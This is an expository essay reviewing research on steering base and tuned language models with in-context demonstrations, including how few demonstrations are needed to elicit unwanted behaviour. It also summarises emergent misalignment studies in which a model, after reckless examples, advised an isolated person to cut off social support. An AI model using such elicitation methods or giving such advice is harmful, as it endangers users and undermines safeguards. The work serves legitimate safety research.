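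Demonstrations whose answers don't match their questions can be worse than no demonstrations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a newer Mistral-7B, using a ten-point scale. The base model scored 6.52 with no demonstrations and 6.99 with URIAL's three. It still scored 6.94 when the demonstrations contained only answers, which agrees with An and colleagues' finding that sample answers are enough. But the score fell to 5.04 when each question was paired with the answer to one of the others, and to 4.13 when the answers came from unrelated kinds of task. By contrast, earlier research had found that random labels did little damage in some classification tasks.

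### A retest on a harder benchmark

Zhao and colleagues also compared URIAL with tuned models on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The comparison included newer models and the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
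|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B, first version | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Lin and colleagues had tested the first two models in the table, and here too URIAL roughly matches tuning on them. It falls behind on the others. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the prompted 70-billion-weight model's score for first answers barely changed, while the tuned version's rose by 1.6 points. The gap seems to have opened mainly because developers got better at tuning, so URIAL's parity with tuned models reflects how good tuning was in 2023.

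The weakness on follow-up questions comes partly from the prompt, because URIAL's examples show only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, the follow-up score of the base Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The tuned version of the model scored 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings, which control how each token is picked from the model's probabilities, rather than from its prompt. At temperature 0 the program running the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. A repetition penalty makes tokens already used less likely. URIAL uses temperature 0 with a repetition penalty. With these settings and no demonstrations, the newer Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at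 higher temperatures, while the tuned version did about equally well at every setting.

This result doesn't hold for all base models. Lin and colleagues also ran Llama 2 at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, and it did badly without demonstrations. Mistral is newer, and its pretraining data may have included more text from AI assistants, which would leave less for the demonstrations to add.

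### More demonstrations, and fine-tuning on the same ones

Recent base models can process fifty demonstrations as well as three, so Zhao and colleagues tested larger numbers by adding random examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality examples generated with a strong language model. First answers improved until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations, then levelled off. With more than 100, Llama-3.1-8B's first answers got slightly worse. Follow-up answers got worse as the number of demonstrations grew, apparently because the model followed their pattern of single exchanges more closely.

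Choosing demonstrations carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth demonstration and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. However, they had selected the demonstrations by their effect on MT-Bench, and the gains on a different test were smaller and less consistent.

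Prompting Mistral-7B with up to 50 examples and fine-tuning it on the same examples gave almost identical first answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. So a prompt is a fair substitute for a small amount of fine-tuning, but the tuned models that URIAL failed to match had much more of it.

The fine-tuned models were clearly better at follow-up questions, even though the examples contained none. They improved at these questions as the number of examples grew, while the prompted models got worse. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models something general about being an assistant, while the prompted models seem to have stuck more closely to the form of the examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, so their results don't show whether a prompt can also replace a small amount of safety fine-tuning.

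URIAL is also weak on instructions with exact requirements. Huang and colleagues used a test of 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check. Llama-2-70B met 31% of them with URIAL, the same as with no added prompt, while its tuned version met 46%. Even the tuned version with 7 billion weights met 42%. URIAL's demonstrations all share one style, and a model that copies it may not follow a request for something else.

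Prompting did better than tuning on a test of factual knowledge. The base Llama-2-70B answered 34% of questions correctly with URIAL and 42% with no added prompt, while the tuned version answered 29%. But only answers in the first sentence counted, so a model that has learned to begin with a greeting loses points even if it then answers correctly.

### Imitating a particular tuned model

High scores don't establish that a prompted base model gives the same answers as a tuned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the answers directly for Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, using open-ended questions such as why parrots can talk or whether the gender wage gap is a myth. They reduced each answer to its set of word stems, then divided the number of stems two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. The resulting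 score ranges from 0 for no shared stems to 1 for identical sets.

Two answers by the tuned Llama 2 to the same question had an average similarity score of 0.34 on one set of questions and 0.36 on another, so a perfect imitation could not be expected to score much higher. With the best prompt, the base model's answers scored 0.33 and 0.31 against the tuned model's. Lake and colleagues conclude from this that tuning brings out a useful part of what base models already produce and does not extend it.

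The prompt that achieved this contained a summary of the tuned model's own answer, so the base model only had to expand an outline, which is much easier than deciding what to say. Lake and colleagues also compared the closest of the base model's five attempts with an average for the tuned model. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can write such an answer, but weaker evidence that a user could get one, because a user without a tuned model has no summary to put in the prompt.

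On one of the two sets of questions, GPT-4 rated the base model's answers 3.08 out of 5 for helpfulness without demonstrations and 4.34 with ordinary URIAL, compared with 4.94 for the tuned model's answers. Part of the difference between the two models is coverage. Asked what to take for a cold, the untuned model might recommend rest in one attempt, warn against antibiotics in another and produce a scrap of computer data in a third. The tuned model put most of the useful advice into one long answer. A user could collect much the same information from the base model by asking repeatedly, but would have to discard the useless output.

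### Newer base models and agent tasks

Language models are now often used as agents, which work through a task in many steps, running commands and reacting to the results. The early evidence on prompted base models is mildly encouraging. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 models 100 exercises that separately tested skills needed to use software tools, such as planning and retrieving the right tool. The 70-billion-weight base model scored 47 with URIAL and 58 with a variant of it, compared with 41 for the tuned version. But that tuned version dates from 2023, and separate exercises don't show whether a model can combine the skills.

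*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer base models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It assumed that base models cannot carry out multi-step tasks from start to finish, because they struggle with complex instructions and many rounds of interaction. It therefore turned records of successful work into about 6,000 questions. Some ask the model to choose the best next step in repairing a program, and others ask it to write the next command. Most prompts include three demonstrations.

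Kimi K2 did best on the software questions, with an average of 53%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 50%. When the task was to write the next command in a repair, no model matched the recorded command more than about 30% of the time. That figure somewhat understates the models' ability, since a different command may work just as well. Models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to have tuned versions that were better at repairing real software. This suggests that pretraining supplies much of what an agent needs, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

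Recognising a good next step is easier than taking fifty good steps in a row while working from a record that includes one's own mistakes. Qin and colleagues did not test whether a prompt could get a base model through a whole task, so their work doesn't rule this out. If it becomes possible, that may be due more to pretraining than to the prompt. Some developers now add records of agents at work to their pretraining text, and Qin and colleagues think this explains why models of similar size score so differently. On the software questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 39% and a rival with 3 billion weights scored 24%.

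### What the first premise may claim

The argument about releasing weights assumes that a few examples in the prompt make a base model act as an assistant. This is well supported for single questions. With a prompt of about a thousand tokens, a capable base model answers like an assistant and declines most openly harmful requests. Its first answer in a conversation is about as good as that of a model fine-tuned on a few dozen examples.

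A prompt can't replace the tuning that developers do today. It came close for Llama 2 and the first Mistral, but fell well short for Llama 3 and GPT-4, especially once the user asked a second question. A prompt will probably be enough for someone who downloads a base model to get an answer to a question, but someone who wants an agent to carry out a long task will probably have to tune the model first or find a version that somebody else has tuned.

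## How examples steer the same model in other directions

URIAL's method would work for characters other than an assistant. If its three demonstrations came from a sarcastic forum writer, a base model would most likely answer the next question with sarcasm. The second premise of the argument about release is that other demonstrations steer a base model *just as well* as URIAL's do. That is a stronger claim, and judging it requires some idea of why demonstrations work.

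### Working out who is writing

The best-known account of in-context learning treats it as inference about where a text comes from. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that documents are coherent. Encyclopaedia biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography from its first words will predict the rest better. Pretraining therefore favours models that infer what kind of document they are in. Demonstrations trigger the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although no real biography jumps between people like this.

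In the formula given earlier for a base model's defaults, P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c), demonstrations change P(c | x), the probability of each kind of writer given the prompt. For two kinds of writer, A and B, and demonstrations d₁ to dₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | d₁, …, dₙ) / P(B | d₁, …, dₙ) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(d₁ | A) / P(d₁ | B)] × … × [P(dₙ | A) / P(dₙ | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the demonstrations. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, before any demonstrations. Each later bracket is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely A is to produce that demonstration than B is. The formula assumes that the demonstrations are independent once the writer is fixed.

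Suppose A is an assistant and B is a sarcastic forum writer, with prior odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that each polite, numbered answer in the prompt is 20 times likelier to come from the assistant. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Polite demonstrations | Odds, assistant to forum writer | Probability of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | about 1 to 50 | 2% |
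| 2 | about 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | about 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | about 160 to 1 | 99.4% |

This would explain several results about prompted assistants. A fourth or fifth demonstration adds little because the first three have already made it nearly certain what kind of writer produced the text. Plain correct answers work less well than styled ones because many kinds of writer could have produced them, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pairing questions with the wrong answers makes results worse because a helpful assistant would be very unlikely to write that.

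The same arithmetic applies when an example favors the forum writer. If a sarcastic answer follows the three polite ones, and the forum writer is 20 times as likely as the assistant to write it, the odds go from 8 to 1 for the assistant to 2.5 to 1 for the forum writer.

### How far models follow this account

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference works under idealised conditions. In their setting, each training document comes from one of a family of "concepts". A concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The language model is assumed to have learned the training distribution perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grows, its most likely answer becomes the best possible one, provided that for every concept c other than the right one, c*,

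Σⱼ KLⱼ(c* ‖ c) > ε

The left side sums how much each token in one demonstration helps to tell c* from c. The right side, ε, is the error from the unnatural joins between demonstrations. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they contain more evidence per join.

The proof also assumes that c* was among the concepts in the training data. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models on an artificial language made from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations when these came from one of the five concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from new ones. It also failed for models trained on only one concept, since their training never required inferring which concept a text came from.

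Natural language is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, dropped that assumption and tested the idea on real GPT models. They trained a small model, with fewer than a billion weights, to represent each task by a few new tokens, then picked the demonstrations that made those tokens most probable, in effect the ones that best identify the task. In models with up to 175 billion weights, the same demonstrations also worked better than those chosen by other methods, on average across eight sets of classification problems. How well a demonstration identifies a task seems to carry over between models, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

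If models do multiply odds, the benefit of extra demonstrations should follow a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived it:

p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

Here p(n) is the probability the model gives to another example of the same kind after seeing n of them, ρₘ is the prior for writer m, Pₘ is the probability that this writer would produce such an example, and K is how much each example counts. In tests on small models, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest. Its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best rival formula. But when they fitted the formulas to all the data, the rival formulas, which don't assume any inference, did about as well, so a good fit is only modest evidence that the models are doing inference.

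They then used the curve to compare the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the tuned model picked it up from demonstrations as readily as the base model did. In the worked example, tuning changes the 1-to-999 odds but not the 20.

The main objection comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial, in no particular order. Its forecast for patient 51 should be the same as its average forecast for patient 100 after it has invented results for the patients in between, because inventing results adds no information. In symbols,

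P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every k, where Zᵢ is the result of patient i. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have it. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some of the experiments, which used simple artificial data. Forecasts were consistent over short stretches and drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

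This does rule out taking the odds formula literally, as does an earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. The formula multiplies odds, which gives the same result in any order. But order usually matters in real documents, so a model could fail the martingale test and still be inferring what kind of document it is in. Later work has kept this looser idea. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to large models and uses the same mathematics to try to explain what happens when researchers alter a model's activations directly. *R²A* (2026) describes a version by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, the Persona Selection Model, in which pretraining gives a model many personas, and later training and the prompt together determine which one appears.

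The argument about release depends only on the looser idea that a handful of demonstrations can move a model towards whichever writer they fit best. If so, whoever writes the prompt has a lot of control over the model's character, even if nobody can calculate the odds exactly.

### A theorem about unwanted behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model's distribution over text into two parts:

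P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the bad part must stay bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Second, the two parts must be distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from the bad part must, on average, raise the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than some fixed amount β. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

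(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences.

In the worked example, the assistant starts with a weight of 1/1000, and each demonstration multiplies its odds by 20. The natural logarithms of 1000 and 20 are about 6.9 and 3.0, so the odds become even after about 2.3 demonstrations. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, which rounds up to four demonstrations.

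The theorem applies to good behaviour as well as bad. If the signs of the scores are reversed, it guarantees a prompt that makes a mostly rude model polite. In this framework, URIAL and its opposite are the same operation, so the premise that both work "just as well" looks natural.

The theorem rests on stronger assumptions than people often suggest when they summarise it as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The paper's own abstract comes close to this summary. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so a rude sentence might have a probability of one in a billion without the model having learned anything like a rude writer. The model's distribution would then have no separate part for a prompt to strengthen, and the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues point out that one can always divide a model's distribution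 into two parts, but leave to future work whether real models divide into parts of the kind the theorem needs.

They also mention other limits. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and a longer text would need its own scoring. They assume the scores are objectively correct. The proof builds its prompt from the bad part of the model, which nobody can extract.

In experiments, Wolf and colleagues represented the unwanted part of a tuned Llama 2 model with a copy they had fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable. They estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, where α is the unwanted part's starting weight, so that weight was one in 66 million or less. Even so, about three sentences were enough to bring out the behaviour in the tuned model. They also report that models straight out of pretraining are easily prompted into behaving badly.

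In the base model, β was about a fifth of its value in the tuned model. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of it in the prompt steers the model more.

The theorem also covers conversations, in which the model's own replies become part of the prompt. A polite refusal is evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text to outweigh it. A fixed system prompt has a similar effect, and the number of extra sentences the user needs is proportional to the system prompt's length. Neither protection works against someone who has the weights, because that person controls the whole prompt.

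### Steering GPT-3 towards truth and falsehood

In an early experiment, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) prompted one base model in opposite directions. The paper introduced 817 questions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest version of GPT-3 answered them under several prompts. The default prompt contained ordinary trivia questions and answers, the "helpful" prompt told the model to be truthful, and the "harmful" prompt showed examples of answers by a conspiracy theorist. Human judges marked each answer as true or false, and as informative or not.

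| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but only because the judges counted "I have no comment" as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by about three percentage points. When asked for great investments with no risk, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" under the helpful prompt and recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies under the harmful one. So it was much easier to make the model more cautious or more conspiratorial than to make it more knowledgeable. With the other prompts tried, including a chat and a long blog post, at most 24% of answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for a human participant.

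The default figure is a little unfair to GPT-3. Just over half of the questions came from a set from which the researchers had removed any that the model consistently got right with the default prompt, which lowers its score under that prompt in particular. But the ranking was the same on the unfiltered questions, with average truth scores of 0.28, 0.60 and 0.16 out of 1. The two contrasting prompts also differed in format, since one gave instructions and the other gave examples. And GPT-3 is now a very old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between changing a model's attitude and improving its answers is still useful.

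### Bad examples and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, report that Afonin's group attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

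Liu and colleagues suspected that the earlier prompts had conflated reading harmful text with being invited to continue it. They put eight pieces of reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, in the prompt of a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most on other subjects, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers were coherent but misaligned.

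With documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. With demonstrations, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 32 points higher for the sports advice. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples, and it remained on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger and health. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

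The inference account predicts this difference, because eight reckless answers by the assistant are strong evidence of how it will answer the next question, while excerpts from somebody else are hardly any evidence. The account also predicts that the effect will spread to unrelated subjects, since a writer who gives reckless advice about money is probably reckless in general. However, Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce much the same pattern. When Gemini was asked to continue in the style of the documents, 54% of its answers were misaligned if the documents were harmful, and none were if the documents were safe.

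Other results fit the account less well. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts, as the model began to refuse, whereas the odds formula predicts that more examples should always strengthen it. Long runs of harmful text may also be evidence of an attempt to manipulate the model, which tuning has taught it to resist.

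The effect also depends on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Tuned open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families did not show it consistently, even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. These results are good evidence that bad examples do not always make a model bad. They are weaker evidence about base models, because all of these models are tuned, and their tuning may have caused the resistance.

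*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against explaining emergent misalignment from fine-tuning as a switch to an evil persona. The researchers fine-tuned several models on harmful data and measured how far each test question was from that data in the original model's activations. The models gave more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This pattern did not appear when a prompt gave a model an evil persona. A persona prompt seems to affect answers to all kinds of questions, while narrow fine-tuning mostly affects answers to questions similar to the training data, so results about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

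### Directions that are harder than others

The odds formula is symmetrical, but the prior odds that go into it are uneven because pretraining text contains far more of some kinds of writing than others. Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse some harmful requests, so demonstrations of compliance have to overcome that tendency. Developers can strengthen it, as Tice and colleagues did by adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training text.

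Someone who writes the whole prompt can easily overcome a low prior with demonstrations. If each one multiplies the odds by 20, five of them turn prior odds of one to a million into odds of about three to one.

The likelihood ratio can be a more serious obstacle. Sarcasm is easy to demonstrate because almost nobody else writes that way. It is harder to demonstrate an accountant who is careful and correct about everything except one obscure tax rule. Nearly all of this writer's answers could equally have come from an ordinary accountant, so each might favour the unusual one by a factor of only 1.05. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, reaching even odds would take 142 demonstrations. In practice it might never happen, since adding demonstrations beyond 100 made one base model's answers slightly worse in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Prompts are therefore best at producing behaviour that is obvious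 from a short sample. A user can describe the unusual accountant in words, but then the result depends on how well a base model follows descriptions, and URIAL's rules worked less well than its examples.

A more basic limit is that demonstrations only reweight what the model has learned. Once they have made one writer, c, much more likely than the others, the answer comes from P(y | x, c), the model's imitation of that writer. Three demonstrations by a structural engineer may make it almost certain that the writer is an engineer, but if the model can't calculate the load on a bridge, it will give a wrong number in an engineer's vocabulary. Small models' failure on concepts missing from their training data is an extreme case of this limit. Developers who filter hazardous material out of pretraining data hope to create the same gap deliberately.

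Prompts can still add information. A user can paste in a table of steel strengths, and a model that knows how to use such a table may then get the calculation right. But the user already had the table, so the model contributed only the skill of applying it.

Output quality also varies with the direction, partly because some behaviours are easier to do well. A sarcastic reply only has to be sarcastic. A conspiracy theory has to be fluent but doesn't have to be true, which may be why GPT-3's answers were just as informative under the harmful prompt as under the default one. Telling someone to cut off their friends takes no expertise either. These are all changes in attitude, for which the second premise is roughly right, at least when the attitude is common in the training text and easy to recognise. Harmful tasks that require expertise are more like the bridge, because the answer has to be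 correct to be useful.

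## What it means to say that weights contain an ability

A model's weights determine whether any prompt can get a correct bridge calculation out of it. When people say that something is "in the weights", they may mean knowledge (the strength of a grade of steel), an ability (working out how much a beam can carry), or a disposition (telling users to have an engineer check the result). The argument about releasing base models is mostly about abilities, but URIAL's success is mainly evidence about dispositions.

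### Knowledge, abilities and dispositions

A model can hold a fact that it can't state. *Inside-Out* (2025) had models answer each factual question 1,000 times, and also ranked candidate answers with a scoring method that drew on the models' internal computations. On 9% of the questions, this method ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Someone could use such a method to find the right answer only if they already had a list of candidates.

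A model's dispositions can also differ from its abilities. GPT-3 could probably have explained the moon landing, but by default it didn't. Conversely, a model that imitates an assistant may offer to book a flight even though it can't.

Abilities are the hardest of the three to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They identify the model with the function that scores possible next tokens, and treat system prompts, filters and the procedure for picking tokens as background conditions. This view suits open weights because their users choose those conditions. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might write malware with help from a model that couldn't write it alone.

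It's unclear what it would mean for a base model to try. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a more practical test. A model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it do the task well. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability, for example by giving the model a French–English dictionary and then asking it to translate single words. The test doesn't settle how much help is too much. It also misses abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, which matter as soon as users have the weights.

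### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

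The researchers tested this by tuning the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others in a uniform style. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with products available in April 2023 on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 58% against Google's Bard. LIMA also tended to beat a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples.

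LIMA's results are good evidence that tuning on a thousand examples can produce a likeable assistant. They are weaker evidence about capabilities, because the prompts were mostly open-ended and the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred. The tuning did less for safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed a refusal or partial refusal, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

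Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores kept rising roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. (This can't go on forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but the researchers ran out of examples before the curves went flat.) When they sorted the mistakes of Llama 3 8B by type, errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning continued to fall.

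They also compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 15% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the other solved 47%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84% of the time. This casts doubt on preference scores as a measure of ability, including many of the scores first used to support the hypothesis.

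The case against the hypothesis itself is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues say it claims that a few examples can "saturate" performance on a task, but Zhou and colleagues claimed only that a few could tune a model sufficiently. If 7,500 mathematics problems help more than 100, the extra problems may be teaching the model to reason or making it more reliable at reasoning it could already do. One of the study's results could support the second reading. Tuning on multi-fact questions raised the share of correct answers about 100 recent news events from 8% to 32%, although the tuning data contained no recent news. The improvement must have come from something already in the model, even if that was only a basis for better guesses.

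### Measuring what the weights contribute

Much of this disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which *LIMA* did not define. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. They define a task T as a collection of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches that score on average:

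C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to be self-contained, so it can't look anything up. For 90% on school mathematics it would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. Now let the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the weights contain about the task:

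I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model can get a high score on many complex tasks of practical interest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can get at each program length rather than setting cut-offs for "short" and "high", which would be arbitrary.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so the experiments give upper limits on its length. Each program was a Python script and its data, and standard software libraries didn't count towards its length. Some programs put a prompt in front of each question, some fine-tuned the model on a few stored examples, and some contained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed prompts and examples with the model itself, so a token that the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂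 p bits. Text the model predicts well therefore adds little to a program's length.

They tested the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, mostly using copies from the end of the first stage of pretraining. This matters for Olmo 3, whose developers added instruction data in the next stage. Given only the question, the models got between 3% and 30% of the school mathematics problems right. A program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72%. If that program was a prompt, as the best very short ones usually were, the script took 3,704 of those bits, leaving about 80 bytes for the compressed examples. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary photograph, reached 78%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. For translation from English to French, a half-kilobyte program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard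 scale. Following instructions with exact requirements took longer programs, with the best scores requiring a little over a megabyte.

The researchers then compared models before and after post-training (here, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Before post-training, the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score for following instructions. Afterwards, making the program longer than about one kilobyte made almost no difference. The change was more extreme for SmolLM3, which needed about 6 gigabytes before post-training to reach its best mathematics score. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the program was presumably a complete retrained copy of the weights.

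Post-training seems to shorten the program because developers have already put most of it into the weights. By this measure, "surfacing" an ability also adds information, often less than a megabyte. Part of the effect is ordinary test preparation, since the post-training data for both models included training material for these two tests. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58% to 83%, a score that no program the researchers tried could reach with the pretrained weights.

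### Random weights, manuals and passwords

A good definition should give sensible answers in awkward cases. Take a model whose weights are still random. A program can make it solve mathematics problems if the program contains a complete trained model and ignores the random weights. It would be absurd to conclude that the random weights contain mathematics, and the definition avoids this, because the program would be just as long without them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also prove a limit:

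C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + O(1)

Here K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the task. So the weights can't contain much more information about a task than the length of that program. Computers usually generate a model's initial weights from a short starting number, which makes their K(θ) tiny. In the experiments, a randomly initialised Olmo 3 scored at most 1.1% in mathematics.

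A manual in the prompt counts as part of the program. The shortest program that translates single French words without a model is roughly a compressed dictionary and a few lines of lookup code. A model that can already translate the words needs only an instruction, but one that can't needs the same dictionary, so its weights contain almost nothing about the task. The measure also covers cases in between, because a manual that the model can mostly predict compresses to a few bits. In the example with the table of steel strengths, a program without a model would need both the table and the engineering. The prompt supplies the table, so the weights contain only the engineering. This is better than asking whether a prompt is "reasonable", because it measures how much the prompt helps instead of allowing or forbidding the help.

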